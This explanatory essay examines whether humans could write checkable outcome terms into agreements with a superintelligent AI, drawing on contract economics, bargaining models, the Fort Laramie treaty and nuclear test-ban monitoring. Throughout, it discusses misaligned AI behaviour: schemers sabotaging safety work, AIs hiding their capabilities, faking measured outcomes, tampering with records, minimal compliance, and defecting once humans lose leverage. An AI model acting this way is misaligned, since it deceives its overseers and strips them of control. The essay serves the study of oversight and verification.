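# Observable outcome terms in agreements with superintelligent AI

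## What is an observable outcome term, and why ask a superintelligence for one?

An observable outcome term is a clause in an agreement in which one side promises a state of the world that the other side can check. Humans might someday make agreements containing such terms with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task, including strategy and persuasion. No agreement with a superintelligence exists, so we have to reason about them from human contracts and treaties, models, and argument, which are weaker guides than a track record would be.

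A human negotiator might want the clauses "you will care about human welfare" and "at least eight billion humans will be alive". To check the first, humans would have to find out what the AI wants. Its conduct won't settle this, because an AI that is indifferent to people but gains from seeming kind will behave kindly for as long as the gain lasts. Humans would therefore have to read its mind correctly, possibly against the resistance of something much cleverer than they are. To check the second clause, they would have to count people. That is a big job, and someone could tamper with the count, but it requires only facts about humans, so the counters can get the number right even if they are completely wrong about the AI's character.

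An agreement here is an exchange of conditional promises in which each side acts, or refrains from acting, because of what the other offers. A developer who trains a rule into a model has not made an agreement with it. An outcome term is a promise about a state of the world, rather than about a motive, a method or a way of thinking. "You will ask a human before you act" is a promise about method, so it isn't an outcome term, even if humans could sometimes check whether it was kept.

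A promise that eight billion humans will be alive guarantees only that number, whereas an AI that cared about human welfare would also look after things nobody thought to write down. The number is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for something people value but find harder to measure. People want humans to survive and live decent lives, and only survival is easy to count.

The number is also a floor, not a quantity to maximise. An AI with a duty to maximise the human population would have a reason to turn every hectare over to housing and feeding more humans. If it only has to keep the population at eight billion or more, it can do that and still pursue its other goals.

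### What the parties can see and what a court can see

Economists who study contracts distinguish between observable and verifiable facts. A fact is observable if the parties to the agreement can see whether it holds. It is verifiable if they could also show it to a third party, such as a court. In *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992) tentatively credit the distinction to Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986).

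Grossman and Hart imagine two firms, each with its own manager. The managers sign a contract, and then each puts effort into making the relationship work. Each sees what the other has done but couldn't prove it to a judge, so no clause can reward good effort or punish bad. The contract also can't order one manager to hand over a share of the benefit they draw from the relationship, because that benefit never shows up in the accounts.

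Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, stated the problem in general terms. The parties often can't describe future circumstances in enough detail for an outsider to confirm later which ones occurred, so their contract has gaps. The 1985 working paper of the same title by Hart and Moore gives a simple case. A buyer and a seller agree today on the later sale of one item. By the time of the sale, both know what the item is worth to the buyer and what it costs the seller to supply. A court can see only whether the item changed hands, how much money passed between them and what messages they exchanged. If the messages are ignored, the contract can set only two prices, one for a sale and one for no sale.

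Suppose the two prices are 10 for a sale and 0 for none, and the item turns out to be worth 8 to the buyer and to cost the seller 5. Both sides know that a sale would create 3 of value, but the buyer refuses to pay 10, and the court can't tell which of them blocked the deal. They have to bargain again, and in Hart and Moore's basic model they settle on a price of 8, which gives the whole gain to the seller. The contract didn't cover this situation, so the outcome depended on each side's bargaining power.

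Hart and Moore give two reasons why such gaps arise, and both problems seem likely to be worse with a superintelligence. First, nobody can describe every relevant circumstance in advance. Hart and Moore list factors such as exchange rates, strikes and a war in the Middle East, and remark that others surely escape anyone's foresight. Second, even a party that could foresee every factor might not know how each would affect its own costs and benefits. Humans bargaining with a superintelligence would be writing terms for a world of technologies they haven't imagined, and they would have to guess how those technologies would affect what they care about.

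One reply is that the parties needn't describe the circumstances. *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* proves that difficulty in describing physical events does not limit the payoffs a contract can achieve, in the class of models this literature usually studies and if nobody renegotiates. The parties write down only the possible payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know them. With an AI, the clause might be "humans will be at least as well off as they are now". But somebody would later have to establish how well off humans are. If the measure is what people report about their own lives, a superintelligence with great powers of persuasion could raise the reports without improving the lives. A payoff clause therefore comes close to "you will care about human welfare", which is the kind of promise that humans couldn't check.

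A superintelligence would probably not answer to any court, so it matters much less whether a term is verifiable, meaning that a court could confirm a breach. The closest comparison is a treaty between states. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, argue that the framers of treaties can choose between coercion by a third party and self-enforcement (where the parties themselves give each other reason to comply), and that for a fair number of agreements the best design limits coercion or does without it. Humans facing a superintelligence would not have that choice. Their agreement would be more like the informal ones within and between firms that Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2002) describe in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, which last because the parties value the future relationship. Such an agreement only requires that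 the parties can observe a breach and that the injured side can then do something about it. Whether humans could respond effectively to a breach by a superintelligence is a separate and harder problem.

Verifiability still has some value because "humans" are not one party. If only a few engineers in one company could detect a breach, it would be observable only in a weak sense. The engineers would still have to convince governments and publics, some of whom would prefer not to believe them, and the AI could argue the other side very well. An outcome term is therefore worth more if many separate groups of people can confirm it and show each other the evidence. That evidence would need to be roughly as good as a court would require, even though no court would hear the case.

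### What people have proposed so far

The small literature on bargaining with AI is mostly about systems much weaker than a superintelligence. *Dealmaking (AI)*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion takes place, defines the idea as a quid pro quo in which AIs agree to be safe and useful and humans promise to compensate them. According to the entry, such deals typically require that the AI lack a decisive strategic advantage (roughly, the ability to overpower everyone else), find the human side credible, and believe that humans could detect a breach. It also helps if the AI's goals take few resources to satisfy.

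The fullest proposal is Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*. A schemer is a misaligned AI that hides its aims and acts strategically, and the essay defines an early one as having at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. Humans would pay such an AI by donating to a foundation. The foundation's trustees would represent the AI's interests, because the law doesn't recognise the AI as a person who can sue. Most of the money would sit in escrow until the dangerous period is over. In return, the AI would stop sabotaging safety research, report security holes it knows about and demonstrate the ways it is misaligned.

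*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a similar bargain. The AI promises to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and receives compensation once humans have verified that it complied and would spend the resources acceptably.

Both proposals are openly limited to AIs well below superintelligence. Redwood Research expects that powerful AIs that want more when more resources are available "will just ignore the offer and try to take over", and that tempting them might require offering a substantial fraction of control over the future. A reader of Nardo's post objected that a sufficiently advanced AI would always gain far more by breaking a deal than by keeping it. Nardo answered "maybe", and said the proposal concerns weaker systems: "Think Claude-5 or -6, not -100 or -1000" (Claude is the model family of the AI company Anthropic).

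Even at that level, checking compliance is an unsolved part of the plan. Some of what humans want to buy is easy to check. If the AI reports a security hole, engineers can confirm whether it exists. A promise not to attempt a takeover is harder to check, and Redwood Research says that commitment problems affect the AI's ability to make one. Its main remedy is for developers to keep good records so that investigators with better tools can work out years later whether the AI kept its side. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, a journalist's survey of the field, mentions the possibility of paying an AI not to kill people and adds that this "seems impossible to verify".

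The survey also reports one of the few experiments, in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do, to see whether this would stop it from deceiving them. In some versions they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time when they offered one, and the money made no more difference than a chance to bring the objection to Fish in person. So an offer can change what a present-day model does. But the experimenters held all the power and received only an objection in plain text, so we can learn very little from it about promises from a stronger party.

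### When the AI is the stronger side

Delayed checking fails first, because it assumes that humans will come through the transition in charge, with intact records and tools they trust. If the counterparty is a superintelligence, humans may never reach that later, safer position, and the AI may be keeping the records. A check therefore has to work while the agreement is running, with instruments that people already understand.

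*Being honest with AIs* describes today's AIs as epistemically vulnerable, because humans control so much of their memories and sensory inputs. A superintelligence might hold that kind of power over humans if their news, statistics and sensors ran through systems it could alter. A population figure from a registry that the AI administers is no better evidence than the AI's own claim.

Then there are the gaps. Grossman and Hart illustrate theirs with a publisher who has contracted with a printer for a certain number of copies and now wants more. The contract has no provision for a second print run, so the decision belongs to whoever owns the press. A superintelligence that ran most of the world's industry would own nearly all the presses, so to speak, and whatever the agreement left out would be its to decide. (Humans could try to keep some of those decisions for themselves, which would be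 a different kind of protection from a promised result.)

The case for outcome terms depends on the possibility of a superintelligence that doesn't much care about people but does keep its agreements, or that has some reason to want humans or other AIs to see it keeping them. The obvious objection, that humans don't need the terms if the superintelligence is benevolent and that a hostile one will ignore them, seems right about those two cases. But an AI that keeps its agreements without caring much about people would do what it had promised, so it matters how definite the promise is. It would know exactly what it had to bring about if it had promised that eight billion people will be alive, but would have almost nothing definite to do if it had promised to care.

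A definite term also helps the humans, because people who disagree bitterly about the AI's character can still agree that the number has fallen below eight billion. Nobody knows how likely an AI of this middling sort is, and someone who thinks it very unlikely should expect little from any clause.

The same precision creates the main danger. An AI that keeps its word and cares about nothing else has every reason to practise least-cost compliance, which means fulfilling the listed terms with as few resources as possible and giving no weight to anything unlisted. It could do this without any ill will toward humans. Feeding, housing and making room for people uses resources that it wants for something else, and the agreement specifies the minimum it must provide.

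### Four families of terms and three tests

Most of the outcome terms that humans might ask for belong to one of four families:

- Population and health terms promise that a certain number of humans will be alive, perhaps with limits on death rates or a minimum life expectancy.
- Territorial terms promise that humans will keep a mapped area of land, sea or space and that the AI will stay out of it.
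- Terms of physical non-interference try to put "leave us alone" into measurable quantities, such as limits on how far the AI may change the air, the temperature or human bodies.
- Resource shares promise humans a stated portion of the available energy or matter, for instance a fraction of the sunlight that now reaches the Earth.

Three questions apply to every observable outcome term. Can humans measure the outcome by their own means, early enough for the answer to matter? What would minimal compliance look like? And what does the term leave out? The last two questions overlap but concern different losses. With minimal compliance, humans get a degraded version of what the AI promised, whereas omissions are matters on which the AI promised nothing, so even generous compliance would not help with them.

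The clause about eight billion people is relatively easy to measure, since states have long counted their populations and independent groups could compare results. But the easiest way to fulfil it might be to keep eight billion people sedated in dormitories, all of them alive by any medical definition. Even if the AI kept them awake, healthy and comfortable, the clause would not specify whether any of them had a say in how the world was run.

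## If humans cannot enforce a promise, what is the use of checking it?

Suppose the agreement promised that eight billion people would be alive, independent groups on every continent correctly find that 7.9 billion are, and the superintelligence doesn't dispute the figure. If humans can do nothing about it, they have only an accurate record of a broken promise. A superintelligence that foresaw this would have had no reason to let the count affect its plans.

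In 2024 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used sunlight to illustrate the objection. He was answering people who expect a superintelligence to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose almost no energy. Yudkowsky replies that the AI would still need a reason to give up that energy. He compares it to Bernard Arnault, who has about $170 billion but will not send a stranger $77, a similar fraction of his wealth. Leaving the gap would give the AI slightly less energy for its goals, so it would close the gap unless something in those goals favoured life on Earth.

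This claim is about motive and depends little on the exact size of the Earth's share. It does require that the AI always has a use for more energy. Yudkowsky defends that premise by arguing that companies train AIs on harder and harder problems and will replace any that turn out to be easygoing. Nobody has observed how much energy a superintelligence would want, so the premise rests on argument alone.

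In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even if AIs need property rules among themselves, those rules could leave humans out. A farmer who takes eggs from his hen doesn't get a reputation as a thief. Two AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build a third AI that both trust. Humans couldn't take part, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a swindle. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human ownership in such a world to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. Nobody could predict when people would stop obeying those laws, but it's safe to say that the arrangement wouldn't last.

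### Power that grows after the signing

Political scientists call a version of this difficulty the commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when some peaceful settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is that a state whose power is rising can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, because once it is stronger it will gain by demanding better ones.

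To illustrate his model with invented numbers, suppose humans are the declining side and an AI is the rising one. They are contesting something worth 1 a year, and each side values next year's share at 90% of this year's, so the whole future stream is worth 10. Humans would win a fight today with a probability of 0.7, but from next year the probability would be only 0.1. Fighting reduces humans' payoff by 0.5, and the winner takes everything from then on.

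If humans fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 = 6.5. If they wait, the AI can demand 95% from next year on, because by then fighting would be worth only 0.05 a year to humans. Even if the AI gave them everything this year, humans would get only 1.45 in total, so they fight. Both sides would prefer a permanent split that gave humans 68% every year. Humans would get 6.8 and the AI would get 3.2, while the AI can expect less than 3 from fighting now. The split fails because both sides already know that the AI would do better by breaking it next year.

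The states in Fearon's model know each other's strength and motives perfectly, so better monitoring wouldn't make their deal hold. This makes the problem he describes a much harder objection to outcome terms than any doubt about the accuracy of a census. His historical example is Russia before 1914. Russian leaders might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans so that Germany and Austria would have no reason to attack early. But once Russia grew stronger, it could have pushed harder there whatever it had promised, and Fearon thinks the offer wouldn't have been worth making.

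He does mention that a rising state can avoid this problem by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let rivals take compensating territory. An AI's promise would therefore be more credible if it came with limits on the growth of the AI's power, and if those limits took effect while humans could still object.

### When do humans stay as well off as before?

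Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, built a model of what bargaining with an increasingly capable AI would leave humans. There is one unit of resources, of which humans get a share $x$ and the AI gets the rest. Human welfare is

$$u_H(x) = 1 - e^{-sx}$$

where $s$ measures how productive resources are in human hands. Welfare rises steeply with the first resources humans get and then levels off. Before AI, humans had everything and $s$ was 1, so their welfare was $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 0.63. This is the baseline, the level against which Mohseni judges whether humans have gained or lost.

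AI technology raises $s$, so humans can live as well as before on less. To find out how much less, set the new welfare equal to the old:

$$1 - e^{-sx} = 1 - e^{-1}$$

The two sides are equal when $sx = 1$, so the share that restores the old level of welfare is $1/s$. If AI makes resources in human hands 20 times as productive, humans need 5% of the total.

The AI produces an amount $\kappa$ of whatever it wants from each unit of resources, so $\kappa$ measures its capability. It reaches full productivity only if humans get at least a minimum share, enough to keep human workers and institutions going. Otherwise its productivity falls to a fraction $\theta$ of the full level, so $\theta$ measures its independence from humans. At $\theta = 0$ it can produce nothing without humans, and at $\theta = 1$ it doesn't need them. Humans may also be able to do damage if bargaining fails, and $\gamma$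 is that damage as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources.

Now take an AI that cares nothing for humans. Without a deal it keeps all the resources and produces $\kappa\theta$, less damage of $\kappa\gamma$. With a deal that leaves humans a large enough share $x$, it produces $\kappa(1-x)$. It prefers the deal only if

$$x < 1 - \theta + \gamma$$

The right-hand side is human leverage: how much the AI needs humans, plus how much they can hurt it. Humans can stay as well off as before only if their leverage exceeds $1/s$. With $s = 20$ and a minimum share of 3%, some cases look like this:

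| Independence ($\theta$) | Damage humans can do ($\gamma$) | Limit on what the AI would leave humans | Can humans get the 5% they need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10% | Yes |
| 1 | 0.08 | 8% | Yes, through threats alone |
| 1 | 0.04 | 4% | No |
| 1 | 0 | Nothing | No |

$\gamma$ can fall from the third row to the fourth even if humans lose no weapons. If the AI's capability doubles and humans can still do only the same absolute damage, $\gamma$ halves.

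A "yes" in the table means only that a good enough deal exists. In the second row, suppose the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and humans would lose half of their former welfare in a breakdown. The AI will then give them only the 3% needed to keep them working, which leaves their welfare at about 0.45, 29% below the old level.

Once humans have no leverage, only the AI's concern for their welfare can keep them at the baseline. Mohseni gives this concern a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which he calls the AI's alignment, and gives the AI's own goal the rest. If the AI is fully independent and has nearly all the bargaining power, $\alpha$ must exceed $\kappa/(\kappa + s/e)$. With $s = 20$, this threshold is about 0.93 when $\kappa$ is 100 and 0.99 when $\kappa$ is 1,000. As Mohseni points out, these numbers depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, but the threshold rises toward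 1 as $\kappa$ grows whatever the units.

These results depend on several assumptions, most of which Mohseni names. He assumes that the AI's independence and bargaining power grow with its capability, that humans stand to lose more if bargaining fails, and that the damage humans can do shrinks relative to the AI's output. If new tasks for humans kept appearing, as some economists think possible, $\theta$ might never reach 1. The requirement of near-perfect alignment also depends on what he calls insatiable goals, meaning that an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to the AI compared with its value to humans. Resources must also be rival, so that the AI loses whatever humans keep. Mohseni agrees that if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching what humans have, humans would keep their baseline.

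Mohseni also doesn't work out the case of an AI that keeps its word without caring about people, a gap that matters for outcome terms in particular. The weight $\alpha$ in his model measures care about human welfare. He says that a constraint inside the AI that still binds after humans have lost their leverage would be a form of alignment, and that seems right. But his model doesn't settle whether keeping a definite promise is an easier trait to produce than near-perfect concern for human welfare.

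### Would a little care be enough?

A natural reply to Yudkowsky's sunlight argument is that if keeping humans takes only a billionth of an AI's resources, even a faint preference for their survival should be enough for the AI to keep them. His argument doesn't rule this out, since it concerns an AI with no such preference.

The reply works for some numbers in Mohseni's model. If $s$ is 300, so that humans need only a third of a percent of the resources, and $\kappa$ is 1, a weight of 1% on human welfare is just enough to keep humans at their former level. But if $\kappa$ doubles, the AI's preferred share leaves them with a little over half of their former welfare. Humans can lose out even if they come to need fewer resources, because the AI may also be finding better uses for those resources. Mohseni accepts that if the productivity of human-held resources grew as fast as the AI's capability,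 the required weight would stay well below 1. He doubts that it would, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

The AI must also care about the right thing. Mohseni shows that an AI that cares about an imperfect proxy for human welfare behaves as if it cared less about human welfare itself. If the AI gives human welfare only a small weight to begin with, there is little margin for that reduction.

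### Would AIs protect human property to protect their own?

Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* argues that AIs could have a reason not to rob humans even if they don't care about them. AIs that own things will want property to be secure, and an AI that helps to rob humans has to worry that it will be robbed next. Assadi compares this to Alaska, where total wealth outside federal property is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because total expropriation would destroy everyone's trust in property. Unlike Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who make a related case for AI rights, he doesn't assume that AIs will want to buy human labour; humans could live entirely on rents and dividends.

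Guive Assadi's main evidence of what happens when a government abolishes property is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks were taking property from people whose work the economy needed. So the collapse is weak evidence about a world in which AIs do all the work and take property from owners who do none.

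The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised much the same objection with Assadi, that the AIs could agree to take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that each AI may one day be obsolete but still own what it earned, so it would not want a rule that takes everything from the useless. This is the best part of his case, but it holds only if the AIs expect to fall behind and can't upgrade themselves to keep up.

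Assadi also says the argument fails if a single AI is dominant, because it has nobody to worry about, or if AIs coordinate almost perfectly, because they don't need the old property system. He estimates a 5 to 10% chance of a runaway improvement in AI software, which could produce a dominant AI. Even without one, AIs might exclude humans from the property system, as the farmer excludes his hen.

A written agreement could make it a bit harder to separate how a superintelligence treats humans from how it would treat other AIs. Farmers make no promises to hens, so their treatment of hens doesn't show whether they keep promises. A superintelligence that signed a treaty with humans and broke it would have shown other AIs that it breaks treaties, though they might still conclude that it breaks them only with humans.

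### When punishment pays

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) gives a simple model of the alternative, in which humans punish the AI themselves. An AI with no concern for humans wants zinc that humans own, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, humans can do nothing or impose a sanction, such as cutting off its electricity or computing power. The AI likes unpunished theft best, trade second and punished theft least. If sanctioning the AI harms humans less than the theft does, the AI expects to be punished and buys the zinc. Otherwise, humans will see the theft and leave it unpunished.

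Thompson says that humans may sensibly tolerate some harms, as societies tolerate some crime. An AI could therefore break an outcome term in small steps, each of which humans can see but would not find worth fighting over.

He then drops the assumption that sanctions work and still finds reasons for the AI to show restraint. If humans can move to a rival AI's territory, the local one has reason to take less. If they can't move, a patient AI will tax them rather than take everything, because ruined people produce little. Suppose stealing everything brings the AI 10 now and 1 a year afterwards, while taxing brings 6 every year. The AI will tax if it values next year's income at 44% or more of this year's. And if the AI has only one chance to take anything, humans can refuse to produce a surplus until it pays in advance.

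In all these cases, humans make something that the AI wants and can't get more easily by itself. An AI that could run the mines better than people do would lose nothing by taking them. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage (even a superior producer gains by leaving some tasks to others), but in Mohseni's terms this shows only that $\theta$ is below 1. Humans must also add more than the share they need to live on. So Thompson's results are reassuring about a superintelligence that still depends on people, but we can infer almost nothing from them about one that doesn't.

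### What a check can still do

Checking a promise is useful when some punishment is possible. Mohseni considers a case where some AIs leave humans 5% of their resources, others leave nothing, and AIs spread in proportion to what they keep. The AIs that leave nothing take over unless the chance of catching one, multiplied by the fraction of its resources it then loses, is at least 5%. Even perfect detection fails if there is no penalty. But if detection improves from 25% to 50%, the penalty needed falls from 20% of the offender's resources to 10%. Better detection makes weak sanctions more effective, which helps a side whose sanctions are getting weaker.

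While humans still have leverage, they could respond to a broken term by stopping the training of a more capable successor, or by withholding chips and electricity. In one respect, a broken promise is also a better trigger for such a response than a dangerous level of ability. Mohseni finds that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even a well-meaning AI may have reason to hide what it can do. An AI that intends to keep its terms has no such reason to hide a census.

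However, an AI that plans to defect can keep every term until humans can no longer respond, so a perfect record up to that point is very weak evidence of what it will do afterwards. Checking still makes the AI comply in the meantime, and humans can use that time. It also catches AIs that misjudge when to defect or can't wait. To make checking more useful, humans would need terms that require the AI to give up something valuable early, such as a share of energy from the first year, so that an unwilling AI has to reveal its unwillingness while humans can still respond.

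Humans who can't punish a violation may be able to report it to someone who can, such as another state that controls the chip supply, or other AIs with their own reasons to want treaties kept. In Mohseni's model, if the monitors come from the AI population itself, detection gets worse as misaligned AIs spread, and past a tipping point nothing restrains them. Humans counting the human population don't have that weakness. But they can't make other AIs willing to act, and if a single AI were dominant, there would be nobody to report to.

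### The Fort Laramie treaty

The treaty that the United States and the Sioux concluded at Fort Laramie in 1868 shows how little a clear and observable term may be worth once the side it protects has lost its leverage. The treaty ended Red Cloud's War, and Teaching American History's *Are Treaties Perpetual?* says the Lakota (the western Sioux) negotiated it from a position of strength. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), it set apart the Great Sioux Reservation, including the Black Hills, for the "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the Sioux. No later treaty could give up any of that land unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. The treaty also promised that no unauthorised person would settle there, which was easy to check because anyone could see whether there were miners in the hills.

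In 1874 an army expedition reported gold in the Black Hills, and miners came. Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* describes how the Army first tried to expel them and then, as their numbers grew, went to war with the Sioux instead. According to the ABA Journal's *Aug. 15, 1876*, President Grant's administration had quietly chosen the trespassers over the treaty. In September 1876 a government commission arrived with new terms already written. It told the Sioux that the United States no longer owed them food rations, and offered rations in exchange for the Black Hills. Only 10% of the adult men signed, but Congress made the terms law in 1877 anyway.

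Both sides understood the boundary and knew it had been breached. The Sioux had lost the power that won them the treaty, and they now depended on the other side for food. Gold had meanwhile given that side more to gain by breaking the promise. In Mohseni's terms, $\gamma$ had fallen and the stronger side had found a new use for the resources.

Breaking treaties did hurt the United States' reputation. Assadi notes that the earlier removal of the Cherokee, who also had treaties, made other tribes slower to trust American offers and worsened the wars that followed. But these consequences were not enough to save the Black Hills.

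The clear terms did help the Sioux much later, once the stronger side had courts willing to rule against their own government. Congress gave the Sioux no way to sue over the land until 1920, and the courts rejected their claim in 1942. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had taken the Black Hills and owed compensation of $17.1 million, the value of the land in 1877, plus interest for more than a century. The ruling didn't return the land, and the Sioux have refused the money, which is now more than $2 billion according to Teaching American History. Nothing guarantees that a superintelligence would ever have an equivalent of those courts, and one old treaty, remembered because it failed, doesn't show how often such promises fail.

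## What makes an outcome checkable without understanding the AI?

Anyone could see the miners in the Black Hills, whatever President Grant intended. Some results a superintelligence might promise would be as easy to check, and others would be much harder. Six properties of a result matter most, because the people checking it would be slower and less clever than the superintelligence.

### Six properties of a checkable quantity

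Humans should be able to measure the quantity with instruments that they built and can repair. A simple seismometer is little more than a weight on a spring. When the ground shakes, the weight lags behind, and the seismometer records the gap between them. A technician can open the case and work out why it gave a particular reading. The technician might not be able to do that with a more sensitive instrument designed by the AI.

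The outcome should be something many people can measure independently. Air temperature is a good example, because rival governments, universities and farmers all own thermometers. To pass off a false value, an AI would have to tamper with nearly all of them or persuade many people that their thermometers were broken.

A small sample should be enough to check a large territory. Suppose an AI promises to stay out of a territory the size of Australia and secretly occupies 1% of it. If people visit 300 points chosen at random, the chance that they all miss the occupied area is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, however large the territory is. Surveys of mortality rely on the same principle. The AI must not be able to predict the points, so dice might be a better way to pick them than a computer.

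The measurement also needs to be compared with a record from before the agreement. Bubbles in polar ice preserve samples of the atmosphere from hundreds of thousands of years ago, so an AI that had changed the air couldn't credibly claim the air had always been that way. A record stored only on servers the AI can alter doesn't give this protection.

People have to be able to detect a violation while they can still respond to it. If something blocked the Sun, they would know within a day. If a pollutant made people less fertile, birth figures wouldn't show it for most of a year, and the number of adults wouldn't fall for nearly two decades.

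Finally, faking the result should take the AI more effort than delivering it. Suppose the AI has promised that normal sunlight will reach a country's farms. To fool wheat farmers, it would have to make the wheat grow, which takes about as much light as it promised. By contrast, if a term were checked against a population figure in a database, the AI could easily fake the result by changing the figure.

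An AI that keeps its word wouldn't fake anything, but humans can't be sure that they are dealing with one. Whether faking an outcome takes more resources than complying also depends on how long the agreement lasts. With invented numbers, suppose that complying takes the AI 5 units of resources a year, and that a convincing fake takes 20 units to set up and 1 unit a year to maintain. Over three years, faking takes 23 units and complying takes 15, but over ten years, faking takes 30 and complying takes 50. A check that is good enough for a short agreement can therefore fail in a permanent one, especially if the AI keeps finding ways to fake with fewer resources.

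### The test-ban network

The best precedent is the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. The treaty prohibits nuclear explosions, and the system checks only whether one has occurred, so its analysts don't need to see a warhead design or enter a weapons laboratory.

The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, is based in Vienna. According to the CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, the finished network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries:

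- 170 seismic stations, 50 primary and 120 auxiliary, measure shock waves in the ground.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations detect sound waves in the oceans.
- 60 infrasound stations detect sound waves in the air that are too low for people to hear.
- 80 radionuclide stations detect radioactive particles or gases from an explosion, and the laboratories help to identify them.

According to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), 301 stations were in place by June 2025, and 292 of them were certified. The organisation's budgets since 1997 have totalled about $3.1 billion. The finished network will have one station for every 1.6 million square kilometres of the Earth's surface, which can be enough because rock, water and wind carry the signals to the stations.

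The network has most of the six properties by design. Local institutions run the stations, so no single government operates the whole system. Technicians calibrate the seismic and infrasound stations every year, and the CTBTO stocks spare parts and trains the operators. It also fits the equipment with tamper-detection devices and adds a digital signature to each station's data. Member states receive the data and can reach their own conclusions.

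One weakness of a promise of "no explosion" is that silence confirms it, and a broken station is silent too. The primary seismic stations supplied about 88% of their data in 2024. Earthquakes help analysts spot faults, because a working station registers them all the time. If a station misses one that its neighbours recorded, analysts know that something is wrong. Some outcome terms avoid this weakness. If people have to answer the door to be counted, a failed count finds too few people, which sets off an alarm.

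North Korea's nuclear test on 9 October 2006 was the network's first real trial, when it was only about 60% operational by the CTBTO's account. The CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* reports that more than twenty seismic stations detected the explosion, including one in South America. Governments had an automatic estimate of its time, location and size in less than two hours. Two days later they had a detailed analysis, which narrowed the site to an area of well under 1,000 square kilometres. The CTBTO could also compare a South Korean station's recordings of the explosion and an earlier earthquake. Explosions and earthquakes tend to look different in such recordings, because an explosion pushes outward in every direction and an earthquake makes rock slide sideways.

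The shock waves alone couldn't prove that the explosion was nuclear. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 km away, detected a raised level of xenon-133, a radioactive gas that can seep up through rock. The CTBTO reported that wind models had predicted the gas would arrive on 22 October and peak on the 23rd and 27th. Anyone who wanted to plant that evidence would have needed to release the right gas and time its arrival to fit the weather.

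North Korea's first declared test released less energy than 1,000 tonnes of TNT, according to *Current topics*, a publication of the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT). The CTBTO's network has since detected all five of the country's later declared tests. The second test, in 2009, was larger than the first, but the CTBTO detected no radioactive traces from it. So radioactive traces, the strongest proof that an explosion was nuclear, can be missing even when the explosion itself is easy to detect.

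### The gap below 500 tonnes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size. In 2019, after reports of secret low-yield tests, a group of senior advisers to the treaty's organisation restated this "Zero-Yield" rule (CTBTO, 2019), which they said all the signatories accept. But the monitoring instruments can only identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

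In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret test in this gap, at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO (2026) replied that its network had detected nothing that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and that later analyses hadn't changed this finding. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, then said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from the site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event that was almost certainly an explosion. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, Yeaw also said that China had muffled the blast by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground chamber so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock.

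The CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. It said they were far below the 500-tonne level and that it couldn't confidently assess their cause from this data alone. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring organisation, told NPR (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026) that the ratios of different seismic waves were consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so he could neither confirm nor deny a test. China called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a pretext to resume its own testing.

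Better analysis may narrow the gap. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reanalyzed the data using waveform cross-correlation, a method that searches recordings for signals resembling those of known past events. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but only once it is in force, which requires ratification by nine more countries.

Governments can also practice detecting violations. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to get better at detecting small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, says the experiment imitated a decoupled test. But people can only practice against methods of concealment they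 know about, and a superintelligence may find others.

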